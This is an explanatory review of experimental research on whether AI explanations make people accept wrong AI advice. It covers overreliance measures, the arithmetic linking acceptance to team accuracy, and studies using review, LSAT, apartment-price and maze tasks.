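# Do AI explanations make people accept wrong AI advice? The experimental evidence

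## How studies measure whether people rely too much on AI advice

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people on questions such as whether to grant bail, whether a patient is likely to return to hospital, or whether a seller is asking too much for a used car. The system recommends an answer (the *AI advice*), and a person accepts or rejects it. Many systems also show an *explanation*, which is anything meant to give reasons for the advice, such as highlighted words or a short written argument.

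The hope behind explanations is that people will notice wrong AI advice when they see the faulty reasoning behind it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of how this could work. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. For a plate of churros with chocolate, a simulated AI gave the wrong answer and displayed four other plates that it classed as similar. Anyone who compared the plates could see that the AI had mistaken the churros for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

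A wrong answer may instead persuade more people if it comes with a plausible reason. Experiments can test which effect occurs, but the result depends a good deal on what the experimenters count.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments in this field follow the same plan. In a recent example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high.

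Researchers need a task with known answers and an AI that is wrong on a fixed share of items. To establish the correct answers in this study, three independent car experts judged each listing without seeing the AI's advice. The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed the listings in advance, and the researchers picked 64 of them so that its advice was right on exactly 75%. They then randomly assigned 240 participants to four groups of 60. The comparison group, called the *prediction-only condition*, saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group saw the verdict with a written explanation, a third saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, and a fourth saw all of these. Each participant made the final decision on 16 cars. Because the groups were assigned at random, a reliable difference between them must come from what they saw on the screen.

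Many experiments ask for the participant's own answer before showing the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this design in 20 of them. Four showed the advice from the start, including some that used both designs. The first answer is useful because a participant who agrees with the AI may already have had the same answer in mind. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only for cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

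Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can itself change how much they rely on it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may cling to their first guess, and that many real decisions include no independent first answer. Answering first is also a form of *cognitive forcing*, the name for interface rules that make people think before they accept advice.

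Explanations come in several forms:

- Highlighted words. In a beer review that the AI classes as positive, the phrases that counted most towards "positive" appear in colour.
- Feature weights. For a loan application, a list might show a steady income counting towards approval and two missed payments counting against it.
- Similar examples, like the four plates shown beside the churros.
- Recognised components. In another version of the food task the AI listed the main ingredients it had detected. On one plate it listed avocado and bacon where there were apples and beets.
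- Written rationales. For a question from a law school admission test, one or two sentences argue for the answer that the AI recommends.
- Worked solutions, such as a path drawn through a maze to the exit that the AI recommends.

The studies differ in how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice, given whatever explanation comes with it. For example, it is easy to see that a path through a maze crosses a wall when the path is drawn, but hard when it is written as a list of left and right turns.

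### Four outcomes

On each item the advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision, if the person picks the right answer instead |

Studies measure *overreliance* as the share of wrong AI advice that people accept. Someone who accepts eight of the AI's ten errors has an overreliance of 80%. *Underreliance* means rejecting correct advice. *Error recovery* is the share of wrong advice that the person replaces with the correct answer.

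In a task with two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one gets the right one, so overreliance and error recovery add up to 100%. With four possible answers, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. The number of options also affects how to read the raw figures. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) notes that someone who guesses at random will match wrong advice half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. An overreliance rate of 50% is therefore equal to chance with two options, but twice the chance rate with four.

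*Discrimination* is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, regardless of how often the person agrees overall. Someone who accepts 90% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice agrees often but does not discriminate at all. Someone who accepts 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice agrees less often but discriminates well. The hope is that explanations will improve discrimination, rather than just persuade people to agree more often.

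### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

Many studies report how accurate the final decisions were; Raees and Papangelis found this figure in 16 of their 22. It depends on three quantities:

team accuracy = pA + (1 − p)C

Here p is the AI's accuracy, A is the share of right advice that people accept, and C is error recovery. The first term covers the items where the AI was right and the person accepted the advice, and the second covers those where the AI was wrong and the person corrected it.

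In an invented example with 100 two-choice items, the AI is right on 80 (p = 0.8). Explanations raise A from 0.80 to 0.90 and lower C from 0.50 to 0.35.

| Invented example, 100 items | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong advice corrected | 10 | 7 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 79 |

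Accuracy rises from 74% to 79%, but people now catch 7 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10, so overreliance rises from 50% to 65%. A paper that reported only accuracy could fairly say that explanations helped, but they made things worse if the person's job is to catch the AI's errors.

Whether these invented people got worse at telling right advice from wrong depends on the measure. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice shrinks from 30 points (80% against 50%) to 25 (90% against 65%). But the standard score from signal detection theory, which allows for the fact that rates cannot exceed 100%, rises from 0.84 to 0.90. Both changes are small. The clearer change is that they accept advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong.

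Agreement alone is enough to produce the gain. Suppose that in a two-choice task people become more willing to accept everything, right or wrong, by the same amount d. Then A rises by d. Acceptance of wrong advice also rises by d, so C falls by d. The change in accuracy is

pd − (1 − p)d = d(2p − 1)

which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With p = 0.8, a uniform rise of 10 points in acceptance adds 6 points of accuracy, although nobody has become any better at spotting errors. With p = 0.95 the same rise adds 9 points. (With more than two options the gain is at least as large, because some of the rejected errors would have ended in another wrong answer anyway.) Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same slope for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

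The used-car experiment came close to this pattern. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the prediction alone to 66.9% with the fullest display. Participants accepted more of the right advice (up from 67.8% to 77.4%) but corrected less of the wrong advice (down from 43.8% to 35.4%). Overall acceptance rose by about 9 points, which at p = 0.75 would alone account for about 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained in accuracy. The drop in corrections is less certain than the rise in accepting right advice, because each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations and a test across all four groups did not detect a difference on those items. For written explanations considered separately, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while correction of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change well within chance. These data show no sign that anyone became better at finding the AI's errors.

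Equal gains in accuracy can come from opposite behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half its advice at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One kind of explanation cuts acceptance to 30%, with people rejecting all the wrong advice but also much of the correct advice. Another raises acceptance to 90%, with people accepting all the wrong advice, so the 10% they reject is all correct. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%.

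Guo and colleagues propose a way to separate errors in how often people follow the AI from errors in when they follow it. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where following it is most likely to help. The difference between the participants' score and the ideal decision-maker's score is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. Any remaining difference between the ideal decision-maker's score and the best attainable score is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom.

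Their split also clears up a confusion about what counts as overreliance. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have accepted too little of the advice. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such experiments come from accepting wrong advice, which is the usual definition of overreliance. Both can be true, because people can accept too little advice overall and still accept too much wrong advice.

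### Why the AI should be about as accurate as the person

*Complementary performance* means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. When accuracy is the goal, this is the usual argument for keeping a person involved in the decision. Many early experiments were unlikely to show it.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) re-examined studies in which explanations had seemed to improve decisions. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Participants would have done better still by accepting all of its answers. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will improve the result, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation informed people or merely persuaded them. People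 also have less to contribute, since the few items that the AI gets wrong may be ones that people get wrong too.

If people and the AI are about equally accurate, people score roughly the same whether they always ignore the AI or always follow it, and they can do better only by choosing well between their own judgement and the AI's. Bansal and colleagues therefore selected review items on which the AI was right 84% of the time, close to people's unaided accuracy in pilot tests. They also paid an extra bonus only for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by always agreeing with the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues did much the same in their maze experiments, where the AI was right 80% of the time and people were right 83.5% of the time.

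Matching is not strictly necessary for complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues concede that a weak partner can still help a strong one if their errors fall on different items, though the effect is harder to detect. The arithmetic of d(2p − 1) also still applies in matched experiments whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so researchers still have to report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Results from matched experiments also carry over less directly to settings where the AI is much better than the person.

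### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many studies simply ask people how much they trust the AI, usually with a few questions at the end. A single rating of the whole system could at best track how often people agree with the AI. It can't show which recommendations they accepted, so it can't show whether they told correct advice from wrong advice.

Stated trust also does not predict very well how often people follow AI advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice. The reported correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions, so the direction of the link is somewhat uncertain. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that they distrusted AI answers, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied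 on them heavily anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues explain that trust and reliance can differ because time pressure, perceived risk and people's confidence in their own ability affect whether they take advice, whatever they think of its source.

The food experiment is more damaging, because a developer who chose between its two designs by survey would have picked the one with which people missed more errors. Participants recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the version that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues also tested another common shortcut, in which people predict the AI's answer instead of making the decision themselves. In that task the preference flipped, and participants trusted the similar plates more.

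## Experiments in which explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants got advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with it than either people or the AI did alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. Participants who saw explanations accepted the AI's advice somewhat more often when it was right. On two of the three tasks, they also did worse when the AI was wrong.

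### Three tasks with a matched AI

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and placed about 100 in each group. Each person did one of three tasks:

- Beer reviews. Participants read 50 reviews and judged whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI was right on 84% of them.
- Book reviews. The task was the same, with 50 reviews of books sold on Amazon. The AI was again right on 84%.
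- Questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants answered 20 logic questions with four options each. The AI was right on 65%, and people in a pilot test were right on 67%.

The pay rewarded people for beating the AI. On the reviews they earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. On the LSAT questions the largest bonus, three dollars, required getting 85% right, which people also could not reach by always agreeing with the AI.

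One group worked without the AI. A second group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score (the AI's estimate of the chance that it is right). The remaining groups saw both of these and an explanation. Comparing them with the second group is a tougher test of explanations than comparing them with people who saw only the recommendation, because the score already gives people a hint about which recommendations to doubt.

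For the reviews, a program highlighted the phrases that contributed most to the AI's answer. No software at the time could write reasonable arguments for LSAT answers, so the researchers took arguments from a test-preparation book and cut each to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote a similar argument for every wrong option. As a result, even when the AI was wrong, participants saw a competent argument for its answer, written by a person.

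People with the AI were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw its advice and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over the confidence score on any task.

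Overall accuracy can stay level while people get worse at catching the AI's errors. In the review tasks, the AI was wrong on 8 items out of 50. If explanations made people accept wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, accepting right advice about 2 points more often would offset the loss. Bansal and colleagues found that, on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same had happened in a pilot study with 150 people and a simpler AI.

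These split results are less certain than the overall ones. Bansal and colleagues plotted them with confidence intervals but reported significance tests only for overall accuracy. Everyone doing a given task also saw the same few AI errors, eight in each set of reviews and seven in the LSAT questions, so the results could depend on those particular errors.

### The exception: book reviews

On book reviews, people who saw highlights were about 5 percentage points more accurate on the reviews the AI got wrong than people who saw only the confidence score. The AI got eight reviews wrong, so the difference is less than half a review per person.

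Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious. Most people working alone correctly judged the reviews the AI got wrong. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so seeing the AI make clear mistakes may have made them wary of it, however convincing the highlights looked. What participants wrote afterwards is consistent with this. Of those sampled from the book-review task, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One person reported following the AI for a few rounds, getting two answers wrong, then going back to reading every review carefully.

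This explains why people might ignore the AI more on book reviews than on beer reviews. It doesn't explain why highlights helped, because the group shown only confidence scores saw the same obvious mistakes. Perhaps the highlights made the mistakes easier to see, as the similar plates did for the churros. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, which attributes the small overall gain on book reviews to people and the AI making similar errors. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the tasks may be responsible.

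### Showing both sides when the AI is unsure

The pilot study suggested a remedy. Some participants saw highlights only for the AI's answer, while others also saw, in a second colour, the phrases that supported the opposite answer. If a review opened with praise and ended in disappointment, a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there. People who saw both sides accepted fewer of the AI's errors but did worse when the AI was right.

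An AI tends to make its mistakes when its confidence is low, so Bansal and colleagues tried to get both benefits with *adaptive explanations*. The program highlighted one side when the AI was confident and both sides when its confidence fell below about 89%. That cutoff split each set of reviews in half, and seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the less confident half.

Adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended. But their final accuracy was no better than with confidence scores alone on any of the tasks. Having a researcher pick out the phrases by hand, instead of the program, made no significant difference on the reviews either. On beer reviews, though, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked version called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

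Suspicion was not enough because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews even in the less confident half. Participants who became equally suspicious of all its advice there would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. To gain from the warning, they had to work out which of the 25 recommendations were wrong, and the highlights may not have helped them do that. The AI's one error in the more confident half came with no warning.

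Few people seem to have used the highlights or arguments to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues categorized a sample of participants' descriptions of how they did the task. About 5% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% mentioned using them to read faster.

### Why earlier results looked better

In the study of fake hotel reviews, explanations had seemed to make people more accurate, but the AI alone did even better. Bansal and colleagues made this comparison for eight studies, including this one, and the table gives six of the others.

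| Task | Measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (a second study) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting whether someone has a high income | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery | Ranking score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
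| Predicting loan defaults | Score scaled from people alone to AI alone | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Estimating apartment prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, the AI did better alone than when a person made the final decision. The remaining study, on a quiz game, gave no exact figure for the AI but reported that it outperformed top players.

In the original study of fake hotel reviews, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan found that explanations raised both people's acceptance of the AI's advice and the accuracy of their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) reexamined those results, separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Explanations had raised acceptance in both, which is enough to raise accuracy when the AI is right 87% of the time, even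 if nobody gets better at spotting its errors.

### Apartment prices: seeing how the model works and missing its errors

Explanations can also make people less likely to notice a model's errors without making them agree with the model more in general. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants used a simple statistical model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York.

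Some participants saw only the model's price, while others also saw exactly how the model calculated it. The simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and subtracted $260,000. A second version used six more facts about the apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which, with one exception, both versions gave the same rounded price. People's estimates could therefore differ only because of how the model was displayed.

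To test whether people would notice a serious error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which makes little sense in a one-bedroom home.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the price from the eight-fact version. The formula therefore did not make people agree with the model more in general, whereas explanations seem to have done so with the fake hotel reviews.

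Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and two further experiments fit this idea. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the formula then did no detectable harm, presumably because they had already noticed the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth, 800 participants saw the model from the start, and the harm returned except among those who were shown a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In that group, people who saw the formula did about as well as people who did not.

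The red message also asked people to take the odd layout into account, so it did more than draw attention to the layout. A system can give such a warning only if it can recognise an unusual case, which the model in this experiment could not do on its own.

### Experiments that found no effect

Zhang and colleagues compared explanations with confidence scores. Their participants guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw the AI's answer and chose between it and their own. In the main experiment, with 72 people, those who saw confidence scores switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high. People who saw no scores switched about equally often at all confidence levels.

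The scores helped people learn when to doubt the AI, but did not make their final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI even when its confidence was low.

Nine more people saw a bar chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, counted for or against the AI's answer. They switched about as often as people who saw the answer alone, whatever the AI's confidence, and were no more accurate. A careful reader could have told from the chart when confidence was low, because the bars for and against would nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead looked at whether the biggest reasons made sense. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looked just as sensible when the AI's confidence was low. With only nine people in the group, the experiment could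 have missed all but a very large effect.

A larger experiment also found no effect of explanations. In 2021 Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, assigned 300 people to six groups of 50. Half predicted incomes, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a short rule that was enough to produce it.

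AI advice improved people's accuracy on the income task but not on the reoffending task, and adding the rules did not detectably improve it on either. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the rules did not measurably change how often they followed it. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but it could have missed a small rise in acceptance.

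The income results also show why a prediction-only condition matters. People who saw the prediction and the rule did clearly better than people with no AI, but most of that benefit came from the prediction. If Alufaisan and colleagues had run only those two groups, they could easily have credited the benefit to the rule.

### Does the content persuade, or is any reason enough?

Where explanations do raise acceptance, people may find the reasons convincing. Or they may relax because the AI has offered a reason at all, whatever it is. (A third possibility, that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, has experiments of its own.)

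The second idea comes from a well-known social psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people at a library copy machine for permission to go first. When the researcher had a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

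Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, also tested explanations, using a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations and one saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

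No one in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did. Those two groups also tended to report more trust in the app.

This is weak evidence that any explanation is enough to make people accept advice. If explanations had no effect, groups this small would still show a gap of four against none about 9% of the time. The salad was also not a wrong answer, since it might have been the better choice for losing weight. And the supposedly empty explanation told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal, because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they had wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

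Other experiments suggest that an explanation's content matters. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw bogus explanations, which were meant to sound plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its answer, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people doing an image-recognition task underestimated the AI's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. That result concerns what people thought of the AI, which may differ from how often they took its advice.

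The two-sided highlights in the review experiments support the same conclusion. People who saw reasons for both answers saw more reasons than people who saw one side, yet they agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low. Any reason may reassure people a little, but which answer the reasons support also matters.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that experiments include a group that sees empty explanations, as drug trials include a placebo group. None of the larger experiments described here had such a group, so it is hard to tell how much of any rise in acceptance came from the content of the explanations.

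### Trust and shifted responsibility

An explanation might also lead people to accept errors indirectly, by making the AI seem competent or by making people feel that it is responsible for the outcome. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) with 200 people, who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw the AI's answer and then decided. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had counted towards that answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time, which meant that accepting more of its right and wrong answers alike would not make participants more accurate.

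Across all participants, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Over the twelve cars, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

After the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who found the reasoning clearer also tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave higher competence and responsibility ratings made more wrong switches. Among people who gave similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer made fewer wrong switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations directly help people catch errors but also hurt them by building trust in the AI and shifting responsibility to it.

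The experiment supports only the first step of that chain. The researchers assigned explanations at random, and the explanations made the AI seem somewhat clearer. But the researchers did not assign trust or responsibility, so the later steps are correlations. Causation could run the other way, because participants gave their ratings after making their decisions. Someone who had followed the AI several times might then call it competent or hold it responsible for the result.

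The direct comparison between the two groups is also much less striking than the chain. The reported correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches is 0.105, which works out to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over twelve cars. With 200 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs. Giving this reminder to a random half of participants would test the responsibility account much more directly.

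## Experiments that vary how hard the explanation is to check

People may accept wrong AI advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. If so, an explanation should reduce this overreliance only when it saves enough of that effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. They used mazes because they could vary the difficulty of both the maze and the explanation. In large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, but a written list of turns made no detectable difference.

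### Relying, solving or checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, whereas earlier researchers had often blamed mental habits, such as sticking with the first answer one sees. A person who receives AI advice can accept it, ignore it and solve the problem alone, or check it. Solving and checking take effort, but they can raise the chance of being right, which may bring money or satisfaction. In their account, people choose whichever option seems to offer the best balance of reward and effort, perhaps unconsciously.

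This would explain why highlights and arguments had so little effect in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. It is easy to tell from a review whether someone liked a beer, so highlights could save readers little work. LSAT questions are hard, but following an argument for one answer may take nearly as much work as finding the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their account in words, but a simple formula shows what it implies. Suppose a right answer is worth b to the person, the AI is right with probability p, and the person working alone is right with probability h. Solving the problem takes effort s. Checking the advice takes effort k and always reveals whether it is right. If the advice is wrong, the person then solves the problem alone.

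| Option | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Accept the advice | pb |
| Solve alone | hb − s |
| Check the advice | pb + (1 − p)(hb − s) − k |

Checking pays better than accepting when

k < (1 − p)(hb − s)

Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents, solving the maze feels like 10 cents' worth of effort, and the AI and the person are each right 80% of the time. Checking is worthwhile only if it feels like less than 6 cents' worth of effort. A person would check a drawn path if that takes 3 cents' worth of effort, but not a written path if that takes 8, even though checking either is easier than solving the maze. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the limit rises to 14 cents, and the written path is worth checking too.

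The formula also implies that learning the AI is wrong helps little when a problem is so hard that the person is unlikely to solve it (h is small). The person can at best guess among the remaining answers.

### Small, medium and large mazes

Each maze had four exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit, and half of the 340 participants in the first experiment also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Some participants did small mazes (10 by 10 grids) and medium ones (25 by 25), while others did only large ones (50 by 50). Everyone practised first, alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was right. The main part gave no feedback and had either 30 small and medium mazes, with six AI errors, or 15 large mazes, with three.

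Vasconcelos and colleagues registered five predictions in advance, and the results supported three. Without a path, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. Adding the path reduced overreliance in large mazes and made no clear difference in small ones. The researchers also predicted that the path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but it did not clearly do so. They expected its effect in large mazes to depend on how much people enjoy hard thinking, but found no sign of this.

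| Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance from the drawn path | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, so 1.74 does not mean 1.74 percentage points. The appendix gives the model's formulas without naming the scale, but it is almost certainly log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. One later comparison, with a group that accepted no wrong answers, has a coefficient of 41.7 and an interval that reaches 153.8. Values that high are possible in log-odds, which have no limit as a rate approaches zero, whereas two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points.

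On this reading, the drawn path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer in large mazes by a factor of about 5.7. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about 15%, and someone who would otherwise accept 80% would accept about 41%. In an unplanned analysis, the path also made final answers in large mazes more accurate.

The result for small mazes is only weak evidence that the path made no difference there. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no difference and counted the prediction as confirmed because the interval included zero. But the interval was so wide that the path could have multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by five or divided them by almost nine. The interval for medium mazes also included zero, and there it counted as a failed prediction. The three estimates rise with maze size, as the account implies. The experiment shows that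 the path helped in large mazes, but it doesn't establish that it helped more there than in smaller ones.

In an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give the same estimates but claim in a chart caption that the path reduced overreliance in medium mazes as well. The later paper does not include that claim.

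### Written paths and obvious errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues made the path harder to check by writing it beside the maze as a list of steps (left, left, up, right, and so on). In both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with the written path as with the drawn one.

An unplanned comparison found no difference in overreliance between the written path and no explanation in mazes of any size. A likely reason is that checking the directions was as complex as solving the maze, according to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The absence of a detectable increase also counts against the idea that any explanation at all reassures people.

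The weakness of this comparison is that Vasconcelos and colleagues did not randomly assign people to see written or drawn paths. They recruited 170 new people to see written paths and compared them with the people who had seen drawn paths in the first experiment. All the participants came from the same website and met the same criteria, so the two groups were probably similar.

The third experiment was designed to make errors impossible to miss. For 16 new people, the drawn path stopped where it hit a wall, while for another 15 it continued past the wall but turned blue. Those who saw the blue path accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

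This 0% rests on only 45 decisions, because each person saw just three AI errors. It has attracted attention because it suggests that overreliance can disappear, but if people really accepted 5% of such errors, 45 independent decisions would still include no accepted errors about one time in ten. The path that stopped at the wall did clearly better than no explanation, but its advantage over an ordinary drawn path could be due to chance.

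A real system could seldom offer the blue path. To change the colour at the right place, it would have to detect that its path had crossed a wall, and it could then look for another exit. Participants who noticed during practice that blue meant an error could also have rejected the answer without following the path. The ordinary drawn path is a better model of a useful explanation, because the person has to find the error.

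### Higher pay and the price of an explanation

If people weigh effort against reward, they should check more when a right answer pays more. In the fourth experiment, 114 people did large mazes, earning 1 cent per right answer on half of them and 50 cents on the other half. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate. The coefficient of 0.93 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by a factor of about 2.5. A person who accepted half of the wrong answers at 1 cent would accept 28% of them at 50 cents.

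Half of these people also saw drawn paths. The paths again reduced overreliance, even when people earned extra money for right answers. The estimated effect was larger than in the first experiment (2.47, against 1.74).

The last experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Each of 76 people repeatedly chose between doing a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's answer and doing it for fewer credits with the path as well. The offer with the path started at 50 credits, then rose to 75 if the person turned it down or fell if they accepted. After five choices, it was close to the amount at which the person had no preference between the two options.

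People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (about 2 cents) for a drawn path than for a written one. Both results match the researchers' predictions. They show that people value a path more when it saves more work, but not how people use it. Someone might pay for a path because it makes errors easy to find, or because it makes accepting the AI's answer feel safer.

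### Explanations that prove an answer right or wrong

In these experiments, whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Participants could therefore tell whether the AI's suggested exit was correct by following the path and checking whether it crossed a wall.

Few explanations are like this. An AI might label a negative beer review positive and highlight the phrases of praise. Those phrases are in the review, so a reader can check every one and find nothing wrong.

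Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. It compares the maze to the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a finished one link by link. An AI adviser is most useful on problems like these, because it can find an answer that would take a person a long time to find but that the person can check quickly.

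Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, like the praise in the beer review. It may also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices it might reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld grant that an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw, such as when an AI that diagnoses lung cancer highlights something outside the lung.

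Whether people can use an explanation to verify an answer also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A drawn path to one exit is no longer enough to verify the answer, because another exit could be closer. They predict that people working with the AI would do better than either people or the AI alone if they were shown the shortest path to each exit, but not if they were shown a path to only one.

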